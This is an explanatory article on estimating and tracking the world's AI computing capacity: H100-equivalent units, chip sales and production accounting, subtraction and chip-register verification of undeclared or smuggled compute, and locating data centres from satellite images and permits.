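# Dark compute: estimating and tracking the world's AI computing capacity

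## What counts as AI compute, and when it counts as hidden

Dark compute is AI computing capacity that exists but is missing from a given observer's count. Examples include a data centre that its owner has not announced and smuggled chips held through a shell company. How much capacity the world has, where it is and who uses it matter to governments that restrict the sale of AI chips, to researchers who forecast AI progress, and to anyone who hopes that states could one day check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Analysts working from public information have a fair idea of how much capacity there is but know much less about who uses it.

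### Chips, data centres and speed

"Compute" means computing power. Advanced AI models run on specialised chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One chip is far too slow for a large model, so operators connect thousands into a cluster inside a data centre, which supplies electricity, cooling and network links. In training, a model learns from data on such a cluster over weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers its users. AI-relevant compute is the capacity of chips that can do either job at scale, which excludes laptops, phones and games consoles.

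Engineers rate a chip by how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second, usually written FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). A petaflop is 10^15 of these and an exaflop is 10^18. The rating means little without the number format, which is how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses to store each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits ("double precision") because small rounding errors accumulate. AI models can work with 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so an AI chip's peak speed usually doubles when the format drops from 16 bits to 8. The same machine can therefore have several accurate but very different ratings.

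Outsiders have a better chance of counting compute than any other technical input to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects. A large cluster needs thousands of them and draws a great deal of power, its owner can lock others out, and its speed can be measured and reported. The supply chain is also narrow. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But a chip count does not measure capability because, as Sastry and colleagues concede, algorithms improve and some dangerous specialised models need little compute.

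### The H100-equivalent

To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, that would have the same computing performance. The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it this way:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

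Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's Trainium2 at about two-thirds of an H100. These ratios compare the chips' peak 8-bit speeds on "dense" operations, which exclude the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because developers now widely use that format for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training.

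The H100e is a ratio of two numbers from specification sheets, so it leaves out anything those numbers don't measure, such as networking speed. After the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia built the H800 for Chinese buyers, with roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower links between chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tallies Chinese chips source by source and counts 116,423 H800s as 116,423 H100e, with no adjustment for the slower links.

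Differences in memory cause more trouble for the formula. Nvidia's later design for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200 but unusually fast memory, which suits it to inference. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. The formula counts these as only 224,000 H100e, even though he thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for inference would raise his figure for chips inside China from about 1.8 million H100e to 3.1 million.

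Epoch AI has since built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, which Li introduces in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. On this index, world capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. American export rules use another unit, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit width so that a chip scores about the same at 8 bits as at 16. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the export threshold on that scale. The H100e is good enough for a rough census and has far wider coverage than any other measure, but it is a poor guide to who can serve the most users.

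### The 6,000-fold claim

Units can be very misleading, as a headline from April 2026 shows. On 21 April Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). The South China Morning Post compared that number with the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and got a ratio of more than 6,000. The Star in Malaysia ran the story under the headline *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

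By division, China's machines on the list must have totaled about 0.3 exaflops. The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a benchmark called Linpack, in 64-bit arithmetic. The ministry's total is in a 16-bit format, according to the World Internet Conference's (2026) account of the announcement. It is presumably a sum of rated speeds, since nobody benchmarks all of a country's machines. The newspaper acknowledges that the two figures are "not directly comparable" and puts the official one at 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard. The difference in number format therefore accounts for a factor of 8 to 16.

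The remaining factor of roughly 380 to 730 comes from the choice of baseline. The Top500 lists machines whose owners volunteer a result on a scientific computing test, which commercial AI data centres seldom do. Jack Dongarra, the list's co-founder, told the newspaper in 2023 that Chinese institutions, once keen participants, had stopped submitting their most advanced machines. The ranking is becoming less representative of AI computing every year. Its November 2026 edition had the fewest new systems in 33 years, which Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

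The baseline proved fragile in June 2026, when a Chinese machine named LineShine entered the list in first place. *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (Davison, 2026) describes it as previously unlisted, and *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its speed as 2.19 exaflops. Adding that one entry to the baseline of 0.3 exaflops lowers the ratio from 6,000 to about 750.

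A count of AI chips is a far better yardstick. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about 0.8 petaflops at 16 bits and counts as about 0.77 of an H100 in Zakaria's tally, so one H100 is worth roughly one petaflop, or a thousandth of an exaflop. The official 1,882 exaflops then come to about 1.9 million H100 equivalents. Zakaria independently estimated that China had about 1.8 million: some 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers. Against that estimate, the gap shrinks from 6,000 times to around 5%.

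The two numbers match more closely than their uncertainty warrants. Zakaria's range for smuggled chips alone is 0.2 to 1.3 million H100e, and the ministry publishes no breakdown of its total by chip or owner. But the comparison still refutes the headline. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026), published by the news agency Xinhua, reports that the official total has since reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, up 146% in a year.

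### Four kinds of dark compute

A large published total can still leave nearly everything about the individual sites unknown, for reasons that range from indifference to crime.

Much AI computing capacity is unpublished, though not necessarily because anyone is hiding it. The United States publishes no national figure because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards. Chip designers do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, and public databases cover only some of the data centres that exist. The LineShine supercomputer did not appear in the Top500 until its owners chose to submit it. A patient analyst can often fill such gaps.

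Other capacity is known to a government but not to the public. CGTN (2026) reports that by late April, China's national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing resources had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million petaflops. Officials can therefore monitor almost three-quarters of the stock through one system, while the public is told the total and that more than 80% of it is in eight hubs. The remaining capacity, about half a million H100e, is in the ministry's count but not yet on the platform. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026) reports that the ministry is automating this monitoring nationwide.

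Sometimes the users of a publicly known data centre are hidden. A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, and a photograph of the data centre's roof doesn't show who is using them. When Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, none would tell him.

Concealed compute is capacity that its owner deliberately hides. The main example today is diversion, which means moving chips to a user or place other than the one declared or licensed. Smuggling into China is the best-known form. A more serious possibility is a covert project, a state-backed effort to build or run advanced AI on concealed compute in breach of an agreement. No such agreement is in force, so covert projects are hypothetical for now, but planners have to allow for them.

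Whether compute counts as hidden depends on who is looking. A smuggled H100 in a Chinese data centre is concealed from the US Commerce Department, yet it may well be included in the ministry's 1,882 exaflops and in reports to the national platform. Military use is even harder to classify. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino found that Chinese military use leaves essentially no public trace, which is equally consistent with a small programme and a large one. Unpublished and concealed sites look the same from outside at first, so a large stock of innocent but unpublished capacity provides good cover for anyone with something to hide.

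### Why anyone wants a total

Officials who administer export controls want a total by country, since without one they cannot tell whether the controls work. Zakaria complains that American policy rests on hunches because no such total exists. A country's total depends on whether it counts the chips located there or the chips its firms can use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute has landed in China since 2022, and 72% in the United States. Zakaria's estimate for China rises to 2.8 million H100e when he includes what Chinese firms rent abroad, which is about 14% of the 20 million he took as the world stock. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, working from the demand side, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he assumed that 20% of the fleet is busy at any moment. Changing that assumption to 10% or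 30% gives 5.6 or 1.9 million.

Forecasters want the world figure because the number of AI chips limits how many experiments laboratories can run, how large a model they can train and how many users they can serve. The figure also changes quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

The most demanding users of compute estimates would be the parties to an agreement on AI, who would need to verify that the others were complying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things that states could verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between declared and undeclared uses. Declared compute is capacity that an owner or government has reported to a verifier, who must then confirm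 that the operator ran the models, data and code it claims. The search for undeclared uses has to cover spare hours at known data centres, as well as hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips that inspectors don't know about.

Checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones require different tools. At a declared site, inspectors could rely on security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables or power sensors. These methods all require access to the site, so they can't be used to find an undeclared cluster elsewhere. For that, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, though they rate the effectiveness of each as unclear. They class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

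In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to confirm that states are not turning declared material into weapons, and it looks for signs of undeclared activity. States also use national technical means, which are their own tools for observing other states from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these to monitor compliance with the missile limits they agreed in 1972. AI has no verification body comparable to the IAEA, so strictly speaking nobody has yet declared any compute.

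If a country declared its AI compute, a verifier would subtract the declared amount from an independent estimate of the total to find how much might be undeclared. Any error in the estimate would carry over into the remainder. Suppose China declared 1.8 million H100e as everything its companies own or rent, and the best outside estimate was Zakaria's 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The remainder could be anywhere from zero to 3 million H100e. Baker and colleagues want to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and an error of that size could hide hundreds of them.

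## Estimating the world total from chip production and sales

The supply chain is the best source for the independent total that a verifier would need. Analysts make a top-down estimate of how many AI chips the industry has made and sold, without knowing where the chips went. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's, which covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It includes chips that smugglers later diverted, since Nvidia records the revenue regardless of who ends up with the hardware.

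### What the factories could have made

An AI chip needs three things that are in short supply. A foundry such as TSMC prints the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the die with data quickly enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then joins die and memory into one component. Nobody can finish more chips than the scarcest of these allows:

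chips made ≤ the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory supplied ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ capacity used per chip)

Packaging and memory, not dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The ceiling also depends on which chips the parts go into. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and its successor, the H200, has 141, so the memory in a million H200s would be enough for nearly 1.8 million H100s. Because the two chips have the same rated arithmetic speed, using the memory for H100s instead of H200s raises the ceiling in H100 equivalents by about three-quarters.

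Production limits are good for ruling out wild claims. To find out how many chips companies actually sold, analysts turn to the accounts.

### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking equipment. In the year to January 2025 the computing part came to $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of this was hardware, splits it among chip models using what executives told investors, and divides each portion by an estimated average price:

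units sold of a model = computing revenue × hardware share × the model's share of sales ÷ average price

Revenue is known more reliably than price in this calculation. Published estimates of an H100's price range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the surrounding server. In the group's model, the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200, excluding the versions for China) accounts for about $126 billion of revenue. That is equivalent to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

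Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on the result. He disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million, counting the two dies in each chip separately.) The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total chip count is only about 2% low, because the two errors nearly cancel. But a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the model is about 7% low in H100 equivalents.

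That is a good result for an outside estimate, and the Nvidia estimate matters most because Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. AMD's sales are harder to estimate because it reports AI chips and ordinary server processors in one revenue line. The main figure available is AMD's statement that its AI chip revenue passed $5 billion in 2024.

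### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges production. Neither company publishes volumes. Broadcom does report revenue from AI semiconductors, about $20 billion in 2025, and its executives have put the share of custom processors at roughly 65%. That makes $13 billion, of which Epoch AI assigns about $12 billion to Google. There is no market price to divide by, so the group constructs one from the estimated cost of the die, memory, packaging and circuit board, plus an allowance for Broadcom's profit:

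price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed margin. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin gives about $14,300. Both margins are within the group's range, but the lower one implies 43% more chips for the same spending. Other analysts put the price of this chip at $8,000 to $13,000.

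The mix of chip models can matter even more. Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January 2026, after experts advised that Google switches to new generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and their cost by 3%, but their computing power by 36%. The mix also matters when comparing companies by spending. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought nearly six times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s, according to Epoch AI's price data.

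Amazon's Trainium2 is the most embarrassing case. In January 2026, Epoch AI first estimated the total at about 2.5 million chips, and wrote in its data table that it was relatively confident the number exceeded 2 million. Analysts had counted chips at two large Amazon campuses, partly from satellite images, and scaled up using a guess at the campuses' share of the total. In February Amazon told investors that just over 1.4 million had "landed". The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e from the world total. A Morgan Stanley forecast from a year earlier, based on TSMC's packaging allocations, had been much closer, at 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025 on top of perhaps 300,000 made in 2024.

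### Chinese production

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, has no public shareholders and does not disclose its chip sales, so estimates rely on analysts' contacts and their knowledge of its suppliers. Epoch AI collected figures for Huawei's two main models in 2025, the Ascend 910B and the stronger 910C, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, the news agency Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The last column below converts these figures to H100e at Epoch AI's rates of about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

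| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | at least 230,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for both models together | | 70,000 to 155,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis and Bernstein differ by 13% on the number of chips but by about 30% on computing power, because they disagree about the mix of chips. The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude those Huawei made with TSMC dies and imported memory before the United States tightened its controls. A wider count that includes these chips is the right one for estimating China's existing stock, while the narrower count is better for forecasting how many chips China can add without foreign parts.

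Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei in 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, seems too narrow. It excludes the estimates from both Bernstein and the Commerce Department. Epoch AI favored SemiAnalysis's estimate because that firm's work is more detailed, and in its data table it describes the ranges for Huawei's unit numbers as "relatively unprincipled". Huawei's specifications are uncertain too. Published speeds for the 910B vary by more than 40%, and the 8-bit speed of the 910C is an assumption.

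Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company is listed in Shanghai and publishes its sales. It reported selling 117,436 units in 2025 across all products. About 7,000 of these were probably small chips for use outside data centres, judging by the revenue from that product line. That leaves about 110,000 AI chips, or only about 29,000 H100e at 0.26 of an H100 each. This fairly precise figure covers a small part of Chinese production, and estimates of the larger part are still uncertain by a factor of three or more.

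### From chips sold to the working stock

Adding up sales overstates what is running, since some chips have failed or gone to scrap and others are still waiting for installation. The installed stock at a date T is:

S(T) = Σ nᵢ(t) × wᵢ × sᵢ(T − t)

Here nᵢ(t) is the number of chips of model i delivered in quarter t, wᵢ is the H100e value of one such chip, and sᵢ is the share of those chips still in service at a given age. The sum runs over all models and all quarters up to T − d, where d is the delay between delivery and operation.

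Chip lifetimes are poorly known. Epoch AI considers three to six years likely but sets s to 1, which assumes that no chip is ever retired. This has little effect on the world total because sales have grown so fast. The quarterly entries for 2022 and 2023 in Epoch AI's data table add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If all of those chips had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the total would have been only 8% lower. A verifier should be more concerned about retirements, because an owner who reports old chips as scrapped might still have them, and 1.6 million H100e is enough for 16 clusters of 100,000.

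The delay between a chip's sale and its first use makes a bigger difference. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to come online, but only 12 million if they take two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year the time had fallen to weeks. But Nvidia often books a sale when the chip goes to a server manufacturer, well before a cloud company receives it. So at the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100e may have been in crates, in transit or in unfinished data halls, with no power use or heat to reveal them.

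### The latest figures

Epoch AI's sales data give 90% intervals for individual chips or quarters. Most of these intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times either way from the middle. The world total should be more certain, since Nvidia dominates it and independent errors partly cancel. The data also leave out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's chips, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes these make up less than 10% of the world's stock, which could still be as much as 2 million H100e.

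Quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. In 2023, when the first H100s met the demand created by ChatGPT, they grew about sixfold in a year. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between products, as Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin generation in the quarter that ended in July. Google's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

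Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100e. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found, it would have reached roughly 31 million by mid-2026. Any such estimate goes out of date quickly. When sales double every nine months, about half of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the past nine months, so a count that is three months old leaves out about a fifth of the stock.

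### Who uses the total

Analysts can divide chip sales among owners with moderate confidence, because a few large companies buy most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. It is harder to identify who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use.

The best evidence of OpenAI's computing capacity is its own statement that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert that power into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A Blackwell in its most common form needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. OpenAI would therefore have 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if all its chips were H100s,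 or 2.3 million if they were all Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, and estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a cross-check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million.

The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the gap. The group estimates that Anthropic has somewhat over a million H100e and that xAI has 600,000 to 700,000, mostly in its two Memphis data centres.

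Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between AI research and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI assumes that the two companies' AI laboratories get roughly half, and concludes that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and recommendation systems. Nobody has published a full breakdown, so even an exact sales total would not show who uses most of the world's AI compute.

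### Accounting by subtraction

The subtraction that would test a country's declaration can also be tried on the whole world, with located chips in place of declared ones:

unlocated = produced − located

Suppose the industry has produced 30 million H100e, give or take 4.5 million, and analysts have located 24 million in known data centres, give or take 2.4 million. (These numbers are invented, and each range is a 90% interval.) The remainder is 6 million. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

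error in the remainder = √(4.5² + 2.4²) ≈ 5.1 million

The unlocated stock is between about 1 million and 11 million H100e. The inputs were uncertain by only 15% and 10%, but the remainder is uncertain by 85%, because subtraction shrinks the quantity without reducing the error. A concealed cluster of 100,000 H100e, large enough for serious AI development, is about a fiftieth of the uncertainty, so its existence would make no visible difference to the result.

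Better estimates would not make the method precise enough. Analysts would have to know total production to within a third of 1% to bring the error in production alone down to 100,000. The model for Nvidia, the best-documented company in the industry, was off by about 7%.

The errors may also be biased in one direction. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. If the located figure is too low everywhere, the remainder is too high, and most of it will be innocent: chips in crates, company server rooms, universities and uncatalogued data centres. Subtraction could reveal a declaration that was too low by millions, but it can't locate individual sites.

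### Tracking chips from the factory

If every chip had a hard-to-forge serial number that the factory recorded, and each later owner had to report any sale, move or disposal, analysts could count the world's chips from a list instead of estimating the total from production and sales. They could identify missing chips by checking which entries nobody can account for, and they would have a serial number and last known owner for each.

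Inspectors would not need to see every chip. If they pick n chips at random from the factory's list and ask the owners to produce them, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the missing share. A hidden cluster of 100,000 out of 30 million is one chip in 300. Checking 900 chips would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, in a case where subtraction had no hope. The sample has to come from the factory's list, since an owner who was hiding chips would leave them off any list of its own. Owners would also have to prove that dead chips were dead. If 1% of all chips had gone to scrap without paperwork, 300,000 innocent gaps would surround the 100,000 that mattered.

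*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for tracking chips rather than buildings. A data centre can occupy an old factory or a tunnel, and a state can build one almost anywhere it can supply power. Inspectors looking for buildings would have to search a whole country and could never be sure they had found them all. Chips are a better starting point because every large AI project needs advanced chips and only a few plants make them. Inspectors could start at those plants and follow the chips to the buildings where they are used.

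This approach is weakest for chips that have already been sold. Nobody kept a common register of them, and the chipmaker's own records may not show who ended up with them. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia sold only about a fifth of its data-centre products, by revenue, as complete H100 servers. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled and resold most of the rest. An agreement could require owners to declare the chips they hold, and those declarations could be compared with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers. But this would depend on old invoices and on the honesty of resellers, some of whom have been smuggling chips.

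The untracked share of computing capacity would fall as the total stock grew. If tracking began with 30 million untracked H100e and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the untracked share would fall to 40% after one year and 16% after two. The amount of untracked capacity would fall only as chips wore out, over three to six years or longer. If an agreement also limited chip production, the untracked share would fall more slowly, so the old chips would matter most under the strictest agreement.

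A register also depends on access to every plant that makes advanced chips. Inspectors at TSMC could not record what Huawei's suppliers produced inside China. Outside estimates of that production for a single year range from under 155,000 H100e to 560,000, and a verifier would have to rely on such estimates unless China consented to inspections at those plants.

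## Locating and measuring data centres from satellite images and public records

Inspectors who can't get into a chip factory can still look for the data centres that house its chips. To make a bottom-up estimate, an analyst finds data centres one by one, estimates the capacity of each and adds up the results. Unlike chip accounting, this method ties compute to an address that somebody could visit, but it takes more steps, and each step adds error.

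Most published work of this kind is open-source intelligence, the analysis of information that anyone may lawfully obtain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one procedure in enough detail for an outsider to check it.

### Finding the site

The first clue is usually a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in a commercial database. For example, Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Knowing only the county, its researchers scanned satellite images, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also discovered Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

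From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Analysts can identify one by the combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. Trucks and loading bays along the edges suggest a warehouse instead. American substations are usually open lots full of metal frames, while those in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside buildings.

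Public records provide details that satellite images don't show. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists how many there are and the capacity of each. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly below it. Grid operators report large new loads, and tax agreements can name the owner. The public utility in Memphis published a satellite image marked with the substations for xAI's Colossus data centre and their capacities. Where permits aren't online, analysts rely instead on tenders, contractors' publicity and local government notices.

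Most errors at this stage are omissions, because analysts have no reason to search an area if no written record points to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since the buildings can be too generic to recognise. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Bottom-up counts therefore depend on someone disclosing information about a site, which is least likely for the sites a verifier would most want to find.

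### Following the construction

Once analysts have a location, they can use a series of images to date each stage of construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images, with pixels ten metres across, which are detailed enough to show when builders clear the land and put on a roof. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels about 30 centimetres across.

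A study by the Federation of American Scientists tested how much satellite images add to what companies announce. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, followed one data centre through construction and labelled the equipment at another that was already running. Both were large, publicly known sites, and the images were ordinary daylight photographs.

The site under construction was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna had announced a 100-megawatt data centre. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before supports this, showing disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and in late August part of the building was still bare foundation. The author notes that Khazna may have meant something else by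 "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but its April release gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

The operating site was Colossus in Memphis, where the analyst found three substations. The analyst estimated that one of them could supply about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the same size as a neighbour whose capacity the utility had published. The utility had announced the same figure for it in May, before the October 2025 image was taken, so the estimate was a consistency check rather than a blind prediction. Counting gas turbines was more useful. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, while permits covered 15, according to the study. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and 12 were visible in October.

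The study makes a good case for using images to check announcements, but it covered only two sites, both already known, so it could not test whether an analyst would find a hidden one. It also argues that images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished building, where little changes on the outside. Before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may also show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

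Dating errors come from the gaps between images. If a building looks unfinished in May and is running in the next image, in August, its start date is uncertain by three months. This matters when a single building can double a site's capacity.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Researchers can therefore estimate IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, from the size of the cooling system. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher on the project, called cooling "pretty useful" for estimating power.

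Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the capacity of a unit depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analyst identifies the units in an image, looks up the capacity the model predicts for them, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts converted from the water flow listed in the building's permit. The researchers assume that a Google site needs at most 20% more power than its computers use, an overhead that allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The IT power there would therefore be between 175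 and 210 megawatts.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Even when they identify the equipment correctly, a unit's true capacity can, according to specifications, be between half and twice the predicted value, depending on how the operator runs it.

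In practice the model has done better than that. Where the group had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The group estimates that 80% of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it on the same reference data. It could be less accurate on unfamiliar designs, such as those in China. For the original Colossus site, the Federation of American Scientists reports cooling-based estimates from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

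Combining sources helps in estimating a data centre's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power per building, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, the analyst can skip the cooling model and calculate the site's compute directly. Usually the number has to come from the power:

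number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which the group sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment. For Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the product of the two is about 1.74. Multiplying the chip's rated 1,200 watts by this factor gives the 2,090 watts per chip in the OpenAI estimate. At that power, a 100-megawatt building could run 48,000 Blackwells, equal to about 120,000 H100e. The same building could run only 69,000 H100s.

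Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains. Epoch AI infers the type from the owner's chip purchases and the opening date, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after their sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of TPU. A wrong guess can change the estimate of computing capacity by a factor of two or more, which is a larger error than is typical for estimates of power.

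This step also makes the bottom-up estimate depend on sales data. The group avoids circular reasoning by using only the ownership data that doesn't come from its own data centre research. Even so, an analyst who subtracts located compute from total production can't treat the errors in the two figures as fully independent. If Google adopted a new chip more slowly than the group believes, both figures would be too high. The error would partly cancel in the subtraction, but comparing the two figures would not reveal it.

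### Horinger and Colossus 2

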